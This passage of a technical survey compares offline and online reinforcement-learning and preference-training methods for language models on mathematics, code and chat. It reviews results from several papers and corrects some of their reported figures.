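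The argument depends on having easier problems that use the same steps and a starting model that sometimes gets them right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training can get stuck if the starting model is poor. Flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the right result also earns reward, so training may reinforce it instead of the correct method. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the emerging view that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

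### Answers from a stronger model

A stronger model can supply correct answers that the starting model would almost never write. If the stronger model solves a problem 60% of the time, at least one of its 8 samples is correct with probability 0.999, however weak the starting model is. Training on these answers, called distillation, is therefore offline training without the limit described at the start of this section. Its successes are weak evidence of what a model can learn from its own stored answers.

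Imitating a stronger model's solutions can improve a model much more than online reinforcement learning does. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after imitating R1's solutions, but 47.0% after a long run of online reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues similarly compared published models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version distilled from R1 scored well above the base model at every number of attempts $k$, unlike the version trained with reinforcement learning. They conclude that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns. However, the published models differed in training data and computing budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher.

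Distillation can also harm an already strong student, as in the experiment by Nikolich and colleagues, because a teacher's solutions may be very different from what the student would write. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get the benefit of distillation from very few teacher solutions. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find the edge of the model's ability. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that edge, 10 the model had solved only after many attempts and 10 it had never solved. The model imitated these solutions and then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times on each of five models.

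On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the guided training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary GRPO varied widely with the starting model. According to the paper's scores, it raised pass@256 by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it also beat guided training on two of the three tests.

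These results warrant caution because the starting scores are implausibly low. Cai and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at 20.3% on MATH-500, but it scored 55.8% on the full MATH test in the DGO experiments. A model distilled from a later version of R1 scored only 15.2%. Some of the gains may therefore come from learning to finish an answer or present it correctly. The paper also reports that 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable, but some of its counts don't match its scores. It lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

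### Imitation before online training

Developers often combine the two approaches by first distilling from a strong model and then training online. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report useful baselines for this in *DaGRPO*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions written by R1. SFT trained the model to imitate these solutions, while GRPO ran for 500 updates, sampling eight answers per problem from the current model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

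| | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.4 | 12.3 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 57.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 46.3 |
| LUFFY | 47.1 | 57.6 |
| DaGRPO | 48.8 | 59.0 |

The second score for SFT followed by GRPO should be 46.3, the average of the three results in that row (67.7, 30.8 and 40.5), not the 49.3 printed in the paper. The corrected score is slightly lower than the score after SFT alone, whereas the printed one makes GRPO seem to restore a little of the general ability that the model lacked after SFT.

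SFT and GRPO did equally well on mathematics, and running SFT and then GRPO added 2.4 points. But on the other subjects, the combined training scored 11 points lower than GRPO alone. This fits the earlier evidence that imitating outside answers does more damage than training on the model's own fresh answers, and suggests that a later online stage doesn't automatically repair that damage. The untrained model's score of 12.3% doesn't show how much it knew, because random guessing on these multiple-choice tests would score around 20%. Many of its answers were presumably not in a readable form.

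LUFFY and DaGRPO avoid a separate imitation stage by adding the stronger model's answers to GRPO's groups. If all eight of the model's own answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Adding one correct answer from R1 raises the mean reward of the group to 0.11. Xie and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so R1's answer gets an advantage of +0.89 and each wrong answer gets -0.11. As the model improves, it produces more of the correct answers in each group itself, and R1's answer has less influence.

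DaGRPO also uses GPT-4o to grade the answers, and ignores any answer too close in quality to answers with the opposite mark. With this filter but no answers from R1, it scored 45.9% on mathematics and 59.9% on the other tests. Adding R1's answers raised the mathematics score by 2.9 points and lowered the score on the other tests by only 0.9. On AIME 2024 the gain was 6.3 points, or about two problems. Since the training set was the same in all these runs, the way the model used R1's solutions probably did more harm than the solutions themselves.

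## Whether the results on mathematics hold for code

Nearly all the comparisons so far used mathematics, where occasional refreshes of the training data worked about as well as constant ones, and a single stored set usually did worse. Code is the other main subject with verifiable rewards, but programs are harder to check than numerical answers, and far fewer groups have compared the methods on code.

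### Tests as rewards

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats a mathematics problem as a programming problem with a single test, which has an empty input and the reference answer as its expected output. Real programming problems need many tests, which take a lot of computing to run. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes starting a separate container for every generated program, because a single problem can have hundreds of tests. When developers train on a stored set of programs, they run the tests only once per program.

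A wrong program can pass all its tests if there are too few of them. A program that gives the right output on 60% of inputs would pass five independent tests 7.8% of the time and ten 0.6% of the time. The training problems in APPS average 5.2 tests each. Jiao and colleagues generated about ten per problem by having a language model write the inputs and taking the most common output of several sampled programs as the expected one. Only 63% of these tests were correct, yet training on them worked at least as well as training on the original tests. The model solved 17.4% of APPS problems with the generated tests and 16.9% with the originals. When they cut the number of generated tests to match the originals, accuracy fell to 14.8%, slightly below the 15.4% the model had scored before this training.

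Better tests can matter as much as a better training method. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench from 54.1% to 57.3% with an existing set of tests, and to 59.1% with the paper's own tests.

Tests also allow partial credit, since a program may pass some and fail others. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives programs a graded reward for partial success. If eight programs all fail a problem with ten tests, all-or-nothing rewards give each an advantage of zero under GRPO. But if two of them pass six tests and the other six pass two, rewarding the share of tests passed gives the two better programs an advantage of +1.73 and the others -0.58, the same as if those two had been correct and the rest wrong. The model can then learn from a problem it can't yet solve, but this also reinforces programs that handle only the easy cases. The developers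 of DeepCoder, the GRPO-trained programming model from the previous section, rewarded only programs that passed every test they ran. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, they wanted to stop the model from memorising answers to public tests or solving only simple edge cases.

Oh and colleagues found that, on mathematics, training updates on similar right and wrong answers conflict, a problem called gradient entanglement. It could be worse for code, because a wrong program can be almost identical to a right one, for example if a loop stops one step too early. *Focused-DPO* (2025) concentrates training on the error-prone points that decide whether a program works. Entanglement should be less of a problem for models that reason at length before they write the program, because their answers differ in much more than a line or two.

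### DPO and PPO on APPS and CodeContests

The best-known evidence that DPO fails on code comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They fine-tuned Code Llama models of three sizes on programming problems, then trained them further with PPO or DPO. In PPO, the model wrote new programs throughout training, and each program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO on APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the researchers used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. They also ran offline DPO on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, using correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

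The table gives the percentage of problems solved. On APPS, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs is correct. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the group checked them against the public tests before submitting ten.

| | Fine-tuned model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0 | – | 20.9 | 29.4 |
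| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7 | – | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS competition, 34B | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Iterative DPO made every model worse, and after offline DPO the largest one wrote meaningless code fragments. PPO helped the two larger models but not the smallest.

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's failure with a small example. A reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. The only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between those two, so it reaches its minimum when the second has zero probability, even if the first has dropped to 0.1 and the third has risen to 0.9. DPO can thus move probability to answers that appear in no preference pair. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because the reference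 model never gives the third answer. PPO also scores samples from the current model, so it would soon detect a wrong third answer.

They expected the danger to grow when the pairs differ from what the model would write, and tested this on APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model. DPO solved 12.8% of the problems with the fine-tuned model as its reference, but 0.24% with the original pretrained model, which was further from the programs in the pairs. PPO dropped only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

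This explanation fits the results, but it concerns programs from outside the model more than programs from an earlier version of it. On CodeContests, both programs in every offline pair came from the dataset. The iterative runs on APPS also used a dataset solution whenever all five of the model's attempts were wrong. On the test problems, the fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct program in five attempts for 38.6% of introductory problems and 10.1% of interview-level ones. If the training problems were about as hard for it, most pairs in these runs contained a dataset solution and one of the model's incorrect programs. A model can tell the two apart by style alone, without learning what makes a program correct.

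PPO also needed careful tuning. The group's basic version scored 18.0% on introductory APPS problems with the largest model, less than half the score before training. That result alone might have suggested that PPO fails on code too. PPO reached 44.4% only after they normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and slowly moved the reference model towards the trained one.

### Iterative DPO that improved a code model

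Jiao and colleagues got better results from DPO on the same benchmark. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on APPS solutions that GPT-4o had written and that passed the tests. They then had the fine-tuned model write its own programs and used the test results to sort these into pairs. With the original tests, plain DPO raised accuracy on APPS from 15.4% to 16.3%. Adding pairs of partial solutions, scored by how often the model could complete them correctly, raised it to 16.9%.

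The group then trained in three rounds with generated tests, and the model wrote new programs for each round. Accuracy on APPS rose to 17.4%, then 18.0%, then 19.1%. With 5,000 test problems, the total gain of 3.7 points is about five times its standard error. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.3% over the same rounds.

So DPO can improve a code model, at least when the model itself wrote both programs in each pair. This plausibly explains why Jiao and colleagues succeeded where Xu and colleagues failed, although the two groups also used different models and formed pairs differently. It is unclear how much the newer programs contributed, because each later round also added problems from another collection. Jiao and colleagues trained no model with PPO or GRPO, so their result doesn't show how much larger the gain from online training would have been.

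### OAPL and DeepCoder

Ritter and colleagues more recently came closer to testing how fresh the programs must be. They tried to match DeepCoder's performance while generating far fewer programs, using OAPL, their loss for training on old answers.

In *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, Agentica describes training the original model from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on about 24,000 problems with tests. It used GRPO without a KL penalty and with several changes from DAPO, including the higher upper clip limit. It ignored answers that exceeded the length limit instead of penalizing them, and raised that limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens during training. Agentica reports 60.6% on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, compared with 53.0% for the starting model.

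Ritter and colleagues used the same starting model and the same problems, in two stages.

1. The starting model wrote eight answers to every problem. After removing the problems with no correct answer, the group trained on the rest for one epoch, or 418 updates, without generating anything new.
2. The resulting model wrote new answers to a random 4,000 of the problems, and the group trained on these for four more epochs.

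The model being trained was therefore up to 418 updates ahead of the model that generated its training answers, compared with 50 or 100 in the mathematics runs. If the stated batch size of 256 is the number of answers, the first stage used about 107,000 answers, which suggests that the filter removed more than 40% of the problems.

On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts from 1 to 20. OAPL used about 200,000 generated answers in training, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, from 650 updates of 1,024 answers each. Answers in DeepCoder's first 160 updates took less compute because they were limited to 16,000 tokens. If each of those counts as half an answer, DeepCoder's total is about 580,000, still nearly three times OAPL's.

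The claim of equal accuracy is less secure than the saving. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published 60.6%, despite trying to match its sampling settings and software, so OAPL matched a lower score than the one Agentica published. Others have reported the same difficulty. The group also tested the model after each of the four epochs in the second stage and used the best result in the comparison, which was on the same problems. Picking the best result could easily have added a point, and each score has a standard error of about three points from the choice of problems alone. However, they didn't tune OAPL's settings for code, so its result may understate what the method can do.

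The length limit also matters. With answers capped at 16,000 tokens, DeepCoder scores 45.6%, below the starting model's 50.2%. Its advantage appears only when longer answers are allowed. Ritter and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, which is fair to both models, but a tighter limit might have changed the ranking.

Despite these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that a strong code model can learn a great deal from two large batches of its own answers. Like the mathematics runs, it doesn't isolate the effect of lag, because the two models were also trained with different loss functions, batch sizes and selections of problems.

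### Comparisons on the same code model

Few studies have trained the same code model with rejection sampling, DPO and GRPO. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on about 3,800 problems. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models to repair short programs with a single faulty line. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. EvalPerf and Mercury are programming tests that also measure how fast the code runs.

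| | Before training | RFT | Offline DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPerf, 7B | 77.5 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 81.4 |
| Mercury, 7B | 77.2 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Debugging, 4B | 36.5 | 41.2 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Debugging, 9B | 41.2 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 63.9 |

In every row, offline DPO did much better than RFT. On debugging, RFT's gain was 25% to 30% of GRPO's, while DPO's was 81% on the smaller model and 68% on the larger. Wrong programs are evidently useful for training even when they come from a stored set, and DPO doesn't generally collapse on code as it did for Xu and colleagues.

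It is less clear whether GRPO beats offline DPO. The two were level on Mercury and DPO was ahead on EvalPerf, but the EvalPerf test included only 109 problems, so a six-point difference could be chance. The training goals also differed, since the DPO figures come from a run that used only pairs of correct and wrong programs, whereas the GRPO run gave extra reward for fast code. A related online method, RLOO, which compares each program with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reached 89.9% on Mercury with the same kind of reward as GRPO.

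Results for the speed of the programs are also mixed. On EvalPerf's efficiency measure, where higher is better, DPO raised the score from 77.6 to 87.6 when half its pairs favoured faster programs, while GRPO raised it to 84.0. On Mercury, which has harder problems, GRPO raised the efficiency score from 74.8 to 79.2, but the same DPO run lowered it to 72.2, and RFT on the fastest correct program for each problem lowered it to 66.4. Feng and colleagues suggest that the starting model's few correct solutions to hard problems were mostly slow, brute-force ones, so even the fastest was a poor example. Online training with a reward for speed can still improve on a correct program, whereas a stored set has no examples better than the starting model's best.

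The debugging results favour GRPO more strongly, with leads of 3.6 and 7.3 points on 1,205 test problems. But rewarding only test results also made the smaller model more likely to edit correct programs. When Zhan and colleagues gave it programs that were already correct and asked for a repair, it left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% after GRPO, while DPO made no difference. The GRPO model broke slightly fewer of these programs than the untrained one, which means many of its edits were unnecessary but harmless.

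Other recent work uses only offline training. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better pass@1 and pass@10, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) trains on CodeNet, a collection of programs submitted to programming sites, and uses their recorded results as rewards. The paper suggests that such programs may be close to on-policy because models learn from so much human code in pretraining. DPO's failure on the CodeContests programs casts doubt on this, although a loss with better limits on wrong answers might avoid that failure.

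None of these groups varied how often a code model generated new programs while keeping the loss, the problems and the tests the same. Lanchantin and colleagues did this for mathematics, and *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) makes a similarly controlled comparison of GRPO and RFT on a counting task. Without such an experiment on code, it is unknown how long developers can wait before generating new programs, or how much of GRPO's lead on debugging comes from using fresh ones.

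## Whether fresh sampling matters more for reasoning than for chat

Developers often choose offline DPO for open-ended chat, because it is simple, and online GRPO for reasoning, according to Lanchantin and colleagues. This makes sense if fresh answers matter more for reasoning than for chat. The closest thing to a direct test didn't find that they do, although there are good reasons to expect it.

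### Reasons to expect a difference

A model can train on an exact reward for longer than on an approximate one. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models on preferences between summaries and between chat replies. Under both online and offline training, answers improved as the models moved away from their starting point, then got worse because the models were exploiting errors in the training signal. In mathematics, however, the long run by Khatri and colleagues was still improving after thousands of updates. If a chat run has to stop early, its stored answers have less time to go out of date.

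Reward quality may also limit how much online training helps. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) summarises earlier comparisons in which PPO beat DPO by only about 1% on average, but by about 10% with a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true standard. PPO and DPO differ in more than whether they use fresh samples, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a mathematics verifier is closer to the gold model than to an ordinary reward model.

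Correct answers can also be rare in reasoning, and a stored set of answers contains no correct ones for problems the starting model can't solve. Chat doesn't really have this problem, because a reward model can rank any two replies.

Reasoning also takes longer answers. If the current model has a 0.1% chance at each token of choosing one that the older model would not have chosen, a 200-token chat reply has an 82% chance of containing no such token, while a 10,000-token solution almost always contains several. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that offline preference training may not correct errors that arise only when the model continues its own text. Long answers also make it harder to correct for the age of the samples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks, a few stale answers with very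 large importance weights dominated the updates. They kept training stable at a lag of 128 updates, partly by lowering the learning rate whenever the effective sample size fell.

DPO also has trouble with long reasoning because right and wrong solutions share many steps. According to Oh and colleagues, this overlap is a main reason preference methods struggle there.

There are also reasons to expect a larger gap in chat. A stored correct solution already gets the highest possible reward, but the best stored chat reply seldom does, so fresh sampling can keep finding replies that score higher. Some of those gains may not be real improvements. Online training searches for replies that the reward model scores highly, and if the language model that judges the benchmark favors the same kinds of replies, the benchmark score rises whether or not people would prefer them. Scores on a mathematics test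 are much harder to inflate in this way.

### Online and offline training on preferences

The older chat experiments nearly all favour online training, but most of them changed more than the age of the answers.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training more carefully than most. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters, both to label the training pairs and to judge the final models. In the offline runs, they trained a language model with 770 million parameters directly on the labelled pairs, using IPO, a loss similar to DPO's. In the online runs, they trained a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs. This model ranked fresh answers from the language model, which was then trained on those rankings with the same loss.

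They compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally did better at a given KL divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, though by less for general chat and harmlessness than for summaries and helpfulness. They tried many settings for offline training and only one for online, which should have favoured the offline runs.

They then saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. In their original order, the pairs would reproduce the online run exactly. In random order, they worked little better than the ordinary offline data, except on general chat, where they came close to online training. So the training set needed a wide range of answers, and the model also had to train on each answer when it was likely to write something similar. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the evidence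 from mathematics that somewhat old answers still work.

Tang and colleagues also built a dataset from the better answers of a fully trained online model, but the offline model trained on it improved only slightly on its starting point. Data close to what the starting model would write worked better.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used human raters to compare online and offline DPO. For online DPO, a small PaLM 2 model wrote two fresh replies at each training step and a much larger one picked the better reply. Offline DPO used an existing set of human preferences. The table gives the raters' choices in percent.

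| | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |

In summarization, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's win rate kept rising and overtook offline DPO's after 4,000. So the stored preferences were good enough for a short run.

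These differences are large, but besides training on its own replies, the online model received new judgements from a much stronger model. Another comparison suggests that the judgements mattered. When raters chose among summaries from four models, they preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and two versions of reinforcement learning with a reward model 6% and 3%. Both reinforcement learning versions also sampled fresh answers, so fresh sampling alone can't explain online DPO's lead.

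### When checking is easier than writing

It isn't obvious why fresh answers should help in chat if they bring no new judgements. In mathematics, a verifier checks whether each new answer is correct, which adds information. In the usual chat setup, a reward model is trained on a fixed set of human preferences and then ranks new answers, so its rankings can only reflect what it learned from that set. Tang and colleagues note that this makes the result less predictable than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the true reward is available.

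*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) makes the puzzle precise. Suppose training seeks a policy with high reward $r$ and high entropy. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, so for any two answers to the same prompt

$$\log\pi(y_1\mid x) - \log\pi(y_2\mid x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences from the difference between two rewards. If the reward model scores two summaries 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the better one with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The best policy makes that summary 2.7 times as likely as the other, and since the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, it implies the same 73%. Fitting a reward model to the preferences and then finding its best policy therefore gives the same policy as fitting one to the preferences directly, which is essentially what DPO does. A similar proof covers training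 with a reference model. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation and a reward model and policy that can represent the same functions.

In practice, the two routes gave different results. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. For the runs the paper calls online, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones.

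| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human preferences | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, with two passes | 52.2 | – |
| DPO on the starting model's own summaries | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on human preferences, then on the new model's own summaries | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The paper uses "online" more loosely than to mean sampling at every update. In the fourth row, the starting model wrote all the summaries, so this is offline training on self-written answers. The last row refreshes the summaries once, which helped the smaller model much more than a second pass through the old data. For the larger model, training on human preferences first was no better than using the starting model's own summaries.

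In another experiment, the starting model wrote all the summaries in the preference data and GPT-4o labelled them. Training on pairs ranked by the reward model then did about as well as offline DPO, which is to be expected because both used much the same summaries. Refreshing the data with summaries from the DPO-trained model still helped.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes the difference to a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model has to learn only the simpler task, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Sampling and training then turn the reward model into a policy, so the search covers only policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search all policies with the same limited data.

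To test whether recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, the researchers varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the summariser picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size. They also tried to remove the gap in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, the refresh raised the score by 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 9.6 points for full summaries on the same size of model. When they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a hidden reference summary, the refresh brought no improvement. Recognising a good summary by that standard is no simpler than writing one, because it requires knowing the reference, which could then be copied.

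The ROUGE-L result is stronger evidence than the two-word summary result, because the argument from length also predicts the latter, without any appeal to checking. A two-word summary gives the model little room to depart from its stored answers.

By this argument, online training should have some advantage in ordinary chat and a larger one in tasks that need long planning, such as extended conversations and tool use. A large advantage in mathematics would be weak support for the theory, even though checking a final number is trivial and finding it may take pages. The theory is about *learning* to check from limited data, and a mathematics verifier does not have to be learned. It compares the result with a stored reference answer, much as ROUGE-L does, and given the reference, writing the right number is no harder than checking it. A better reason to expect an advantage in mathematics is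 that the verifier grades each new solution correctly.

### The same comparison on mathematics and chat

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online training on reasoning and chat tasks, using the same starting model for both. For chat, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored its replies with the reward model Athene-RM-8B. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results, and the table gives the scores in percent.

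| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |
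| Offline DPO's share of online DPO's gain | 46% | 44% | 24% | 46% |

(The paper's main chat table has its headings in the wrong order, as a later table that repeats some of the scores makes clear. The paper's claim that online DPO beat offline DPO by 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard seems to follow those headings. With the columns matched correctly, the figures are about 58% and 44%.)

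Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on MATH-500, 44% on NuminaMath and 55% on AMC23. These mathematics shares are about the same as the chat shares or higher, whereas they should be lower if fresh answers mattered more for reasoning. The pattern doesn't reverse when the comparison is with GRPO's gain, where the shares are 51% to 59% on mathematics and 27% to 54% on chat.

The shares are less precise than they look. If the starting model, offline DPO and online DPO score $s$, $o$ and $n$, the share is $S = (o-s)/(n-s)$, and its standard error is roughly

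$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_o^2 + S^2\sigma_n^2 + (1-S)^2\sigma_s^2}}{n-s}.$$

Based on the reported standard errors, the error in this share is 17 percentage points for MATH-500 and 13 for NuminaMath. For AMC23 it is more than 80, which makes that share practically meaningless. On AlpacaEval the error is only 3 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and 7 with GPT-4o, because the gains are much larger. The difference between 56% on MATH-500 and 46% on AlpacaEval could easily be due to chance. None of these errors include the variation between training runs.

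Percentage points may also be a poor unit, because the same gain can be harder to achieve near the top of the scale. Measuring the gains in log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, gives offline DPO a share of 55% on MATH-500 and 43% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106, so the choice of scale makes little difference.

The semi-online runs also give no evidence that chat tolerates staler answers than mathematics does. Refreshing every 10 updates was about as good as online DPO on three of the four chat measures, but 7 points worse on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o. Refreshing every 100 updates did no harm on mathematics, but was too unstable to use with the chat settings.

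### How much of the chat gain is exploitation?

Online training may have raised the chat scores partly by matching the judge's preferences, in which case the real advantage of fresh answers in chat is smaller than the table suggests. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO took the 8-billion-parameter model from 32.0% to 62.8% on AlpacaEval, far above the 43.5% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Training on 1,000 prompts is unlikely to have made the smaller model that much more useful. On Arena-Hard it stayed behind the larger model, at 50.4% against 56.4%, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

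Lanchantin and colleagues guarded against the reward model's bias toward long replies by choosing each run's best checkpoint with a length-adjusted reward. AlpacaEval also corrects for length. Neither adjustment would correct for a bias that the reward model and the judges share toward some other feature, such as a confident tone or neat formatting.

A rough calculation shows how much exploitation would change the comparison. Suppose offline DPO's 25.9-point gain on AlpacaEval is all real. For that to be 56% of online DPO's gain, as on MATH-500, online DPO's real gain would have to be about 46 points instead of 55.8, so about 9 points would have to be spurious, which is quite possible. For it to be 80%, which would mean that fresh answers mattered much less in chat, about 23 points would have to be spurious, or more than three quarters of online DPO's lead over offline DPO.

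Other studies make it unlikely that exploitation explains the whole advantage of online training in chat. Exploitation inflates a score only to the extent that the judge has the same weaknesses as the reward model. In the study by Guo and colleagues, human raters preferred online DPO even though its training signal came from a language model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also compared its models without GPT-4o, by measuring how well each fitted the human preferences while staying close to the reference model, and training on the model's own summaries still came out ahead. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, exploiting the small preference model eventually lowered the score, because the larger model that acted as judge didn't share all its errors.

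### Other differences between the two halves

The chat training set had only 1,000 prompts, while the mathematics set had about 260,000 problems. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates amount to about 47 passes through the chat prompts, whereas one pass through the mathematics set took roughly 4,000 updates. If the offline chat run kept one pair of replies per prompt, it trained on each pair up to 47 times, while the online run got a new pair every time. Offline DPO might have done better with 48,000 different prompts, each used once, and WildChat is large enough to supply them. Choosing the best checkpoint would have limited the damage from overfitting, but it couldn't add new examples. The small prompt set therefore probably made the gap between online and offline training on chat look larger than it would be with more prompts.

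The mathematics gap may instead be partly due to the reference model, which only the online and semi-online DPO runs replaced during training. If so, offline DPO's true share on mathematics would be even higher.

DPO also used a different $\beta$, the coefficient that keeps the model near its reference, for each task. It was 0.1 on mathematics and 0.01 on chat, so the chat models were freer to move away from the reference. Entropy fell less on chat than on mathematics, perhaps because the chat rewards were graded instead of all-or-nothing. The chat samples therefore stayed more varied, which may have kept online training useful for longer.

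The mathematics and chat tasks overlapped somewhat. Online DPO on mathematics alone raised the model's score on Arena-Hard from 27.8% to 34.9% and on AlpacaEval from 32.0% to 36.2%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that both benchmarks include mathematics and programming prompts. Training the model on mathematics after chat also raised its AlpacaEval score, from 62.8% to 71.9%.

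The experiment hardly tested the effect of length, which is one of the main reasons to expect a larger gap in reasoning. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens on mathematics and 1,024 on chat. Current reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem, and stored answers of that length may go out of date much faster. The experiment also used only one starting model. There was no sign that fresh sampling matters more for short mathematical reasoning than for chat, but the question remains open for long reasoning.

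### Comparing one study with another

The summarisation experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* allow a similar calculation. With the smaller model, DPO on human preferences achieved 79% of the gain from DPO on the starting model's own summaries. With the larger model, it achieved 81%. These shares are much higher than Lanchantin and colleagues found on either task, but they are measured against a weaker method, because the runs on the model's own summaries used a single batch and never refreshed it.

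The early work on mathematics by Pang and colleagues, who trained in long rounds, is a fairer comparison. In both studies, one can ask how much of the gain from two rounds came from the first.

| | First round's share of the two-round gain |
|---|---|
| School arithmetic, 70 billion parameters | 78% |
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters | 71% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters | 84% |

The arithmetic figure is between the two summarization figures, so this comparison doesn't show that refreshing the data helps reasoning more either. The comparison is loose because the models were very different and the first round used the model's own answers for arithmetic but existing human preferences for summaries.

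Findings differ on whether the gap between online and offline training shrinks as models grow. Tang and colleagues found that it persisted in larger language models, while *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge programs, reports that it shrank. On a test of picking the best of several candidates, GRPO led offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 at 14 billion. At the larger size, offline DPO also used less than a quarter of the compute to match a version of GRPO that makes several updates on each batch of answers.
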